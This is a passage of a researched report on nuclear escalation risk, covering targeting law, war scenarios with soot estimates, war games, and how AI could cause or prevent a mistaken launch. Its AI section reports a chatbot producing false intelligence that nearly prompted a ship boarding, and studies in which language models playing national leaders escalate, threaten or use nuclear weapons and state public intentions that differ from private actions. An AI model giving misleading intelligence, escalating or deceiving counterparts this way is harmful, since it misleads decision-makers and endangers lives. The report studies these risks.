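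Law has since changed American targeting. *Creeds and Contestation* (2025), by Janina Dill of Oxford University and Scott Sagan, traces the change, partly through interviews with nine former officials. In 1963 the Pentagon assigned 533 warheads to urban industry and government control, aiming to kill about 30% of the population of the Soviet bloc. Since 2013 official guidance has required nuclear plans to follow the laws of armed conflict, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Lawyers now take part in planning, and planners have narrowed the list of industrial targets.

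The law allows strikes on many targets near civilians. Dill and Sagan argue that the United States interprets the rules unusually loosely, so planners can still target political command posts and military sites whose destruction would kill huge numbers of people. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a 1982 briefing for Reagan listed Soviet leaders and their offices among the main targets. Such offices tend to be in capital cities. Dill and Sagan want planners to model the long-term effects of nuclear strikes and weigh them before approving a target.

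The share of warheads that would land near cities is uncertain. The National Academies assumed 20% in its large-war scenario, the 1983 paper on nuclear winter also used 20%, and the 1985 review used 28%. These are outsiders' assumptions, but they are close enough to each other to use in the cases below.

### Why a small mistake might stay small

The case for restraint is strongest when the alarm involves few missiles and relations are calm. One missile cannot destroy the American or Russian arsenal, so leaders lose little by waiting to see where it lands. They also have no war aims to pursue, and the government responsible for the mistake has a strong reason to explain it.

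False alarms that leaders can easily dismiss are the least likely to cause a war. A false warning is more likely to lead to a launch if it shows an attack large enough to threaten the whole missile force, as the American displays did in 1979 and 1980. Wars that begin with a false alarm would therefore tend to begin with large launches, even if most false alarms show small attacks.

The next three cases use two estimates of soot. The higher one comes from the closest match among Xia's six published cases. The lower one is a range from the multiplication in the section on soot, which gave 0.6 to 24 Tg for the 400 warheads in or near cities in the large war.

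### One missile fired by accident

The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. If a fault launched a single American missile without an order, it should therefore come down in the open ocean. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, warned that a Russian missile might revert to its wartime target.

1. Satellites in the other country detect a single launch, and radars follow the missile.
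2. The government that lost the missile has up to about half an hour to call and explain.
3. The leaders on the receiving end wait, because most of their forces will survive whatever happens. Waiting is harder if they fear an explosion that would kill them or blind their radars.
4. If the warhead lands on a city, they may do nothing, demand compensation or strike back on a similar scale.

A single missile can still do great damage, since some Russian ones carry as many as ten warheads. Suppose that ten 100-kiloton warheads hit cities and the other side replies with ten more. Xia's 47 Tg case has 500 such explosions over cities, so at the same rate the soot would be

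20 × 47 Tg ÷ 500 ≈ 1.9 Tg,

less than half of Xia's smallest case. Millions of people might die, but the climate would not threaten the species. This case could become a much larger one if the attacked country took the first explosions for the start of a full attack.

### Land-based missiles launched on a false warning

Suppose a false alarm convinces the American president that hundreds of Russian missiles are coming, and he orders the land-based force to fire.

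1. About 400 missiles, each with one warhead, leave their silos for Russian silos, bases and command posts.
2. No Russian warheads arrive. The Americans realise their mistake within half an hour, and perhaps much sooner, but cannot call the missiles back.
3. They warn Moscow. Russian leaders must decide whether to believe that 400 approaching warheads are an accident and that no more will follow.
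4. If they launch their own land-based missiles, they send roughly 900 warheads. The American president now faces a real attack and still has his submarines.

If both sides stop there, they will have used about 1,300 warheads. If 20% of those fell in or near cities, that would be about 260 warheads, and 28% would be about 360. In the closest published scenario, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode over cities and produce 37 Tg of soot. Scaling down the estimates for the large war gives 0.4 to 16 Tg.

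The share of Russian targets near cities could be higher, because the American silos would be empty and Russian planners might prefer to hit ports, air bases and factories. The Russian launch would also be a deliberate response to a real attack. The error would affect only the American decision to launch, and correcting it would come too late to help the Russian leader.

A war started by a false alarm might be larger than a planned one. In a surprise attack, the aggressor would try to destroy as many enemy missiles as possible on the ground, which would reduce the retaliation. After a false alarm in a crisis, both countries could have their forces ready and launch them before many were destroyed.

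### A conventional war that escalates by stages

The third case begins with a conventional war between Russia and NATO.

1. Conventional strikes destroy some Russian launchers and radars that also serve nuclear forces.
2. Russia, which is losing ground, uses a few shorter-range nuclear weapons against military targets to force a halt.
3. NATO replies in kind, and the exchange spreads to air bases, ports and headquarters.
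4. One government fears that it is about to lose its long-range missiles and launches them, and the other does the same.

The National Academies' large-war scenario follows this pattern, with shorter-range weapons fired in the region before the long-range ones. Its 400 warheads fired at urban areas make it closest to Xia's 47 Tg case. A war that began over Taiwan could follow a similar course with fewer weapons. The National Academies' scenario for a war between the United States and China has 180 warheads fired at urban areas, which is closest to the 37 Tg case if most of them are powerful.

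| Case | Warheads, both sides | In or near cities | Nearest published case | Range from the multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile, with an equal reply | 1 to 20 | 0 to 20 | Below 5 Tg | Up to about 1 Tg |
| Land-based missiles on a false warning | about 1,300 | about 260 | 37 Tg | 0.4 to 16 Tg |
| Escalation between Russia and NATO | 2,000 | 400 | 47 Tg | 0.6 to 24 Tg |

All three totals are far below 150 Tg of soot. Producing that much would take more than twice as many explosions over cities as there are warheads in the third case. Even with 47 Tg, Xia's model leaves enough food for 4.2 billion people. But the totals could be higher. If Russia and the United States used all 8,100 warheads in their military stockpiles and a fifth fell near cities, there would be 1,620 urban explosions. Linear interpolation between Xia's two largest cases gives about 77 Tg of soot for that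 many explosions.

A war that escalates in stages gives leaders the most chances to stop, but it could also become the largest. They could halt after the first explosion or the hundredth, so most wars of this kind might end well below the figures in the table.

### Perimeter and the reply from a destroyed capital

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow, and put it into service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes how it worked in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders would first have to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the military command, the authority to launch passed to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the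 nuclear missiles.

Hoffman writes that designers considered a version of Perimeter with no people in it, but the Soviet leadership rejected the idea. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. How it works now is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that officers still make the final decision.

Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trust it to retaliate if they are killed have less need to fire on an unconfirmed warning. The greater worry is that it could make a war larger. If the system were active in a crisis and one stray warhead destroyed the command in Moscow, officers with almost no information would have to decide whether to launch a large part of the Russian arsenal. Johnson's 1964 instructions created a similar danger, because the loss of the president could turn a limited attack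 into an all-out war.

### Can limited nuclear war stay limited?

Strategists have argued about this since the 1950s. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. He put an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion on rung 15, which he called "barely nuclear war". He thought governments could bargain and pause on many rungs above it.

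Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, argued that limits in war hold when both sides can recognise them without talking. "No nuclear weapons" is one such limit, but no equally obvious line separates ten weapons from a hundred. He thought nuclear threats worked largely because a war might get out of hand. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) quotes him as writing that large-scale use of American nuclear weapons in Europe should make inadvertent war "frighteningly probable".

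The best-known official test of whether a nuclear war would stay limited is Proud Prophet, a war game that the Pentagon ran in June 1983 with real war plans and the secret participation of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the Soviet team answered limited American strikes with a massive attack. Half a billion simulated deaths followed in the first exchanges. Much of the official record is still secret, and Americans played the Soviet side.

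NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise that November also ended in all-out escalation. When a limited strike failed to stop the enemy, commanders requested "follow on use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive. But NATO wrote the scenario to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, so the exercise is poor evidence of what commanders would choose to do.

In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran the same war game 15 times and let the players decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China teams used them in seven games, and three games ended in what the researchers call a nuclear holocaust. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that China withdrew from Taiwan in five games, and that neither side had used nuclear weapons in four of those.

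One of the games shows how a nuclear war might stop. China struck Taiwanese troops, and the United States destroyed the Chinese forces on the island with eight warheads. Both sides then accepted a return to the prewar status quo. In two other games, the United States tried to destroy China's nuclear forces with a large first strike, but China's surviving mobile missiles destroyed several American cities, and the China teams still got a favourable outcome.

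Two Washington think tanks have reached more hopeful conclusions from exercises about Taiwan. CNAS (2024) found that exchanges of short-range weapons might continue without leading to general nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation (2026) thought both sides could avoid escalating to a large strategic exchange, though the smaller nuclear war might go on for a long time without a winner.

None of these results gives a probability. Cancian warns that his players acted as military commanders, with politics mostly left out, and that real leaders might be more cautious. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, American military games usually end soon after nuclear escalation begins, because nobody can say how it would continue. The only nuclear attacks in history were on a country without nuclear weapons. Ruhl concludes that experts' theories remain untested and are often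 untestable, and asks how closely even carefully designed games resemble real wars.

In the Taiwan series of war games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and defeat threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. This suggests that fear of defeat makes a war hard to stop. A missile fired by accident in peacetime creates no such fear, so leaders should find it easier to stop. Leaders who launched a large attack on a false warning might want to stop just as much, but the attacked country would have only minutes to decide whether to trust an enemy whose warheads were already in the air.

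### Choosing targets for smoke

Someone who wanted the most smoke would first retarget warheads from silos and airfields to cities. If all 2,000 warheads in the large war were 100-kiloton weapons used on cities, linear interpolation between Xia's cases would give about 87 Tg of smoke, nearly twice the figure for the third case. Smoke would increase less than the number of urban strikes, which would rise fivefold, because the first few hundred weapons would already have burned the targets with the most fuel.

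The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the whole world. From 500 to 4,400 weapons, each extra explosion adds about 0.026 Tg. If all 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles exploded over cities at that rate, the total would be

150 + (9,745 − 4,400) × 0.026 ≈ 290 Tg.

That is about twice the largest common estimate for a nuclear war and below the lowest estimate for the asteroid. It could be too low, because an attacker who also struck neutral countries could hit many more crowded cities. It could also be much too high, because it uses the soot estimates that the weapons laboratories dispute. No single government could carry out such an attack. Russia's entire stockpile is about 4,400 warheads, and many lack the range to reach distant cities.

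Oil would be another target. The world keeps roughly eight billion barrels in storage, or about 1.1 billion tonnes. Burning all of it would produce about 50 Tg of soot, at 45 grams per kilogram of oil. Getting the soot into the upper atmosphere would be harder. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and the wells burned for months, but nearly all the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere.

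An attacker could also wait for the northern spring or summer, when strong sunlight would help lift the soot and the darkness would ruin that year's crops, whereas a false alarm could come in any season. But nobody could arrange calm, humid weather over every city at once.

Planners can use the same knowledge to reduce smoke. If both countries moved the 400 urban strikes in the large war to targets in open country, they would remove nearly all of its soot. They would have to make that change in peacetime, and it would protect the climate whether the war began on purpose or because of a faulty sensor.

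## How AI could cause or prevent a launch by mistake

Governments decide in peacetime how much of the work between a sensor reading and a launch order to give to software. That software can include artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs that classify objects on radar, or large language models, the programs behind chatbots. As far as outsiders know, no country lets AI order a nuclear launch. The more immediate danger is that AI gives false information to the people who decide whether to launch. RAND's team worried about AI that deceives leaders, but an ordinary error could mislead them just as badly.

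### Scharre and Depp in 2024 and 2026

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military technology, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could be disastrous in nuclear operations if states used it badly, but that good use could lower the risk by improving early warning and making a country's forces more likely to survive a first strike. They wanted to combine the speed and precision of machines with human judgement, and they wanted nuclear-armed states to agree to keep humans in control.

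Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported that nuclear AI was taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications from hackers, but the department was mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. If they are right, a serious AI error in the next few years is more likely to begin in a conventional military headquarters than in a nuclear warning centre.

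The one hint of closer involvement is an internal Pentagon memo, reported in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. It suggested that the military was using AI from the American company Anthropic in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defence, which could mean anything from drafting documents to working on live systems. The Pentagon has since called for the military to stop using the company's technology, so it is unclear whether this work continues.

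### Sensing and warning

American warning systems are already partly automatic, and the military wants to automate more. Agahi gives two examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. No public evidence shows that the United States now uses AI to determine whether it is under attack.

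If such software labelled a space launch as a missile attack, the label would appear on an officer's screen and lead to the same conferences as any other warning. Staff could still check a second kind of sensor and telephone the radar sites, which is how the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were caught.

Combining the data could weaken those checks. In June 1980, officers were suspicious partly because each command post saw a different attack. If one program had merged the data and sent every post the same picture, they would have lost that clue. A merged display can also hide a disagreement between radar and satellites by reducing it to a single score, such as "87% likely". Designers could avoid this by showing each sensor's data next to the combined judgement.

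### The Chinese ship of spring 2026

The clearest public example of an AI error reaching American commanders began with a question about cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people who knew about it.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had information during the war with Iran about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, supplied by Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst put it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard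 intelligence report and circulated it.

The military made plans to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

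Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the flawed analysis apparently looked like conventional intelligence because its format was familiar. He adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or a government system. It is also unclear what made officials look again. A routine check before every boarding would be more reassuring than a lucky question from one officer. All four sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did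 not answer CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

The claim that the error almost started a war is one person's judgement. For a boarding to end in nuclear war, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting would have had to spread, and one side would have had to use nuclear weapons. That would have been inadvertent escalation. Nobody thought missiles were on their way, so the case is only indirect evidence about mistaken launches.

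The United States once made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. The dispute stayed peaceful, which suggests that false intelligence about a Chinese cargo need not lead to fighting. But the two governments had weeks to argue in 1993, whereas American forces were already fighting in the region when they nearly boarded the suspected ship in 2026, before anyone had rechecked the report.

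### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and miss errors it does not flag. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that the ship incident looks like a textbook example.

The description fits the analyst better than the officers who planned the boarding. The analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's wrong answer about the cargo. The officers seem not to have known that AI was involved, so they trusted a familiar kind of document and had no reason to give it the extra doubt a chatbot's answer deserves. Labeling the AI-assisted passages might have helped them more than training in how to use chatbots.

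Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about what it is based on.

Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people spending less and less time checking language models' answers, and relying on those answers even when they knew they were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots give users false confidence by flattering them. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI could discourage experienced analysts from using the gut feeling that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov used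 that kind of judgement when he doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles.

Adding more people helps only if they check independently. Suppose that three officers in turn read a false report, and that each would catch the error 60% of the time by going back to the evidence. The chance that all three miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

If the second and third officers accept whatever the first has approved, the chance is 40%, even though three people have signed the report.

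### Advice, planning and communications

AI could influence an American president's launch decision through the people who brief him, though there is no public sign that he would consult a language model himself during an emergency conference. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes AI support for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An officer who had used a chatbot to summarise an enemy's recent behaviour might tell the president that an attack looked likely, without either of them knowing how weak the evidence was. The remaining check would be for an adviser to ask where the claim came from, during a conference that might last less than ten minutes.

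Mistakes in planning would come much earlier. If the Pentagon used AI to prepare nuclear options, as it already does for some conventional operations, a wrong coordinate or an underestimate of deaths could stay in a plan for years. Planners would have months to find the error, far more time than anyone has in a crisis. If they missed it, the president would be unlikely to notice it while choosing quickly between prepared options.

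The known use of AI in nuclear communications is cybersecurity. Software that looks for intruders could mistake a genuine message for an attack and block it. In a crisis, leaders who suddenly lost contact with a missile base might suspect sabotage. Officers could check over a line that does not depend on the same software, such as the voice lines that NORAD kept open after the false alarms of 1980. A forged launch order would be much harder to get through, because it would need valid codes.

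### Conventional strikes near nuclear forces

Militaries use AI much more heavily in conventional war. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that in Iran, AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military choose targets. Palantir has since changed the software to review the intelligence again before making recommendations. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blame people. Both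 accounts may be right, since people are responsible for keeping a database up to date, and software can pass an old entry to commanders who assume someone has checked it.

An outdated entry could also lead to a strike on nuclear forces. If a base had received nuclear missiles since the last update, a commander might approve a conventional strike on it, believing the war would stay conventional.

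The main check is that a person approves each target. But American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. If one team reviewed that many in 24 hours, it would have 86 seconds for each, and 20 teams sharing the work would have about 29 minutes. Planners can review the first day's targets before a war starts, but they have much less time for targets that appear during the war. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it erred up to 10% of the time.

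AI could also increase the danger by working well. Mobile missiles and submarines can survive a first strike because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to track, the country that owned them would have more reason to fire early in a crisis, and its leaders would have less time to question a false alarm.

### The case that AI lowers the risk

AI might prevent some of the errors that have caused false alarms. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and software that could recognise a faulty sensor. The table applies these and similar ideas to four past alarms.

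| Alarm | Cause | What AI might have done | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A simulated attack on live screens | Flagged an attack that no sensor had detected | By Brown's account, officers noticed this within about a minute |
| June 1980 | A chip that turned zeros into twos | Recognised that the numbers made no sense | NORAD's own software fix missed the fault three days later |
| September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Compared the glare with the heat of real launches | Engineers might have had no examples of such glare |
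| January 1995 | A research rocket | Matched the rocket with Norway's notice | Someone would have had to enter the notice |

AI looks most useful for false alarms like the one in 1983, when the sensor itself was wrong. The rocket in 1995 was real, but its purpose was unclear. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of politics and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

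Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. In the busiest year that Barrett and colleagues used for their fault tree, American staff had 255 minor warnings to explain. At the team's average of 3.5 minutes each, they would have been working on one for

255 × 3.5 ≈ 890 minutes,

or about 15 hours of the year. If AI halved the average, it would also halve the chance that a warning was still unexplained at any given moment. That matters most in a crisis. The gain would disappear if the military used the extra minutes to launch sooner.

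Software could also catch some human mistakes. A good tracking system might have raised an alarm in 2007, when an aircrew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States. But a simpler inventory system could do that without AI.

### Why most alarms would still be false

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for almost never happens. Suppose that AI examines 100 suspicious events a year, and that it is right 99.9% of the time, both when there is an attack and when there is not. Suppose also that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average. In an average year there would be

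100 × 0.001 = 0.1 false alarms

and

0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 correct alarms.

The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

0.001 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

An officer who knew only that the system was 99.9% accurate might think an alarm was almost certainly genuine, even though about 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

A second, equally accurate detector can help greatly if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. In the table, an alarm counts only when every detector in use signals an attack.

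| Detectors | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.0001 | 91% |
| Two, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 0.01 | 9% |

The last row shows the danger of using the same AI, or two programs trained on the same data, to interpret both radar and satellite signals. The sensors would still work on different physical principles, but the software could misread both signals in the same way.

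The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a month-long crisis with eight suspicious events and one detector, an alarm is about 93% likely to be real if the chance of an attack that month is one in ten. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the alarm is only about 11% likely to be real. Leaders who wrongly believed that an enemy was about to strike would treat the second alarm like the first, and a more accurate detector would not correct that belief.

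Better detectors could still greatly reduce the risk if AI made serious false alarms ten times rarer and people stayed as sceptical as before. In the calm version of the fault tree, a serious alarm has about a 1.5% chance of reaching the leaders. If staff trusted the new system so much that 15% of its serious alarms got through, the yearly risk would be the same as before AI. At 30%, it would be twice as high.

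Also, nobody could confirm the 99.9% figure in advance. Engineers have data from many missile tests and space launches but none from a large nuclear attack, so they would have to use simulations to estimate how often the software would miss one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one model played eight invented countries interacting over 14 turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

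Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match.

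Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The program disclosed the accident only to that model, so the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack, much as Russian leaders would if the United States launched missiles because of a false alarm.

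Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from using them, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, and under pressure they at most reduced the violence.

Time limits changed the results sharply. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won a third and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. These percentages are rough because each model played only 12 games against its rivals, but they suggest that tests without time pressure may reveal little about how a model would behave with ten minutes left.

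In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger set of tests in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team tested eight models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the danger. They asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

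In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose these options more often when the question described the country's survival as in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

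The most worrying result is how inconsistent the models were. All five answers to the same question matched in only 43% of the escalation cases. A model whose recommendation might change if the question were repeated would be a poor guide in a crisis, and an officer who asked only once would not notice the problem.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Touchent, which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Such a large effect makes it hard to treat a model's recommendations on nuclear weapons as settled.

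This also means people can make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. They argued that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their result is encouraging, but it might be just as easy to make a model more aggressive.

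These games are weak evidence about command systems. No country is known to give a language model the role that Payne's models played, and the leading developers have released stronger models since these tests. A model may also respond differently to an exercise than to a real emergency, and multiple-choice questions can leave out the answer it would have given.

There are also few comparisons with people. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of a war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But human players often use nuclear weapons in games too, as the China teams did in the Taiwan series. The experiments give more reason to doubt that models are consistent than to think they are more warlike than people.

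### Whether AI would change the size of a war

Most of these errors would affect the chance that a war starts. If a false warning from AI led a president to launch the land-based missiles, the attack would be the same size as one caused by a faulty chip, because both would follow the same prepared plans. The maximum amount of soot that present weapons could produce would also stay the same.

AI could still make a war larger by speeding it up. Suppose two countries fire a total of 20 warheads in each round, and their governments need a day to agree on a ceasefire. With six hours between rounds, they would fire 80 warheads before the ceasefire. If AI found targets and assessed damage fast enough to cut that interval to one hour, they would fire 480. If every warhead were a 100-kiloton weapon that exploded over a city, the slower war would produce about 8 Tg of soot by the scaling used earlier,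 and the faster one would be close to Xia's 47 Tg case.

In a conventional war that escalates by stages, faster targeting with AI could remove some of the chances to stop before any nuclear weapon explodes. Leaders could slow the escalation by refusing to rush their decisions to keep up with the software, but this would be harder if they thought the enemy was using AI to find their remaining missiles.

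AI might also limit the harm from an accidental launch by helping to run missile defences. Senior American officers see a key role for it in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. A defence that could destroy one stray missile might stop an accidental launch from killing anyone, but it would be much less likely to stop hundreds of warheads. Russia and China might also respond to the defence by building more missiles and planning to fire more of them at once, which would make any later launch on a false alarm larger.

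## What rules and safeguards keep the launch decision with humans

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches as AI develops. These are political promises without inspections, and they differ in how much of the chain from sensor to launch they cover.

The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain declared the same year that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. France joined both countries in a similar commitment at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the French and British wording, which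 covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" means that human control covers the warnings and assessments that lead to a launch order, as well as the order itself.

China made its promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 wording, because a state could keep the promise even if software wrote every assessment its leader read.

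A month later, Congress put a mild version of the rule into law. The defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. A stricter bill from 2023 would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

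Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but sets no rule for AI. India's doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a nuclear strike. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, by contrast, calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. Officers with standing orders may launch that strike rather than a machine, but either arrangement could turn a limited attack into a nuclear war.

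### The General Assembly's vote

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025. It demanded that states keep human control and oversight of their nuclear command systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

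The Assembly's two main reasons were that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to act, and that it could malfunction, let in intruders or produce false and misleading results. Either problem could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) states that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, which would put China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions.

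Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it feared a step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024.

A government could vote against resolution 80/23, a non-binding General Assembly resolution, without wanting machines to launch nuclear weapons. Its demand for human control covers the whole command system, including communications and early warning, which are already partly automated. The resolution also ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states are reluctant to discuss a timetable for that. These objections to the wording are understandable, but they do not explain why a government would decline to publish its own policy.

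In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on governing AI. The draft does not cover military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Russia and the United States helped weaken an agreement on autonomous weapons that month, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

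### What stands in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times (*‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November.

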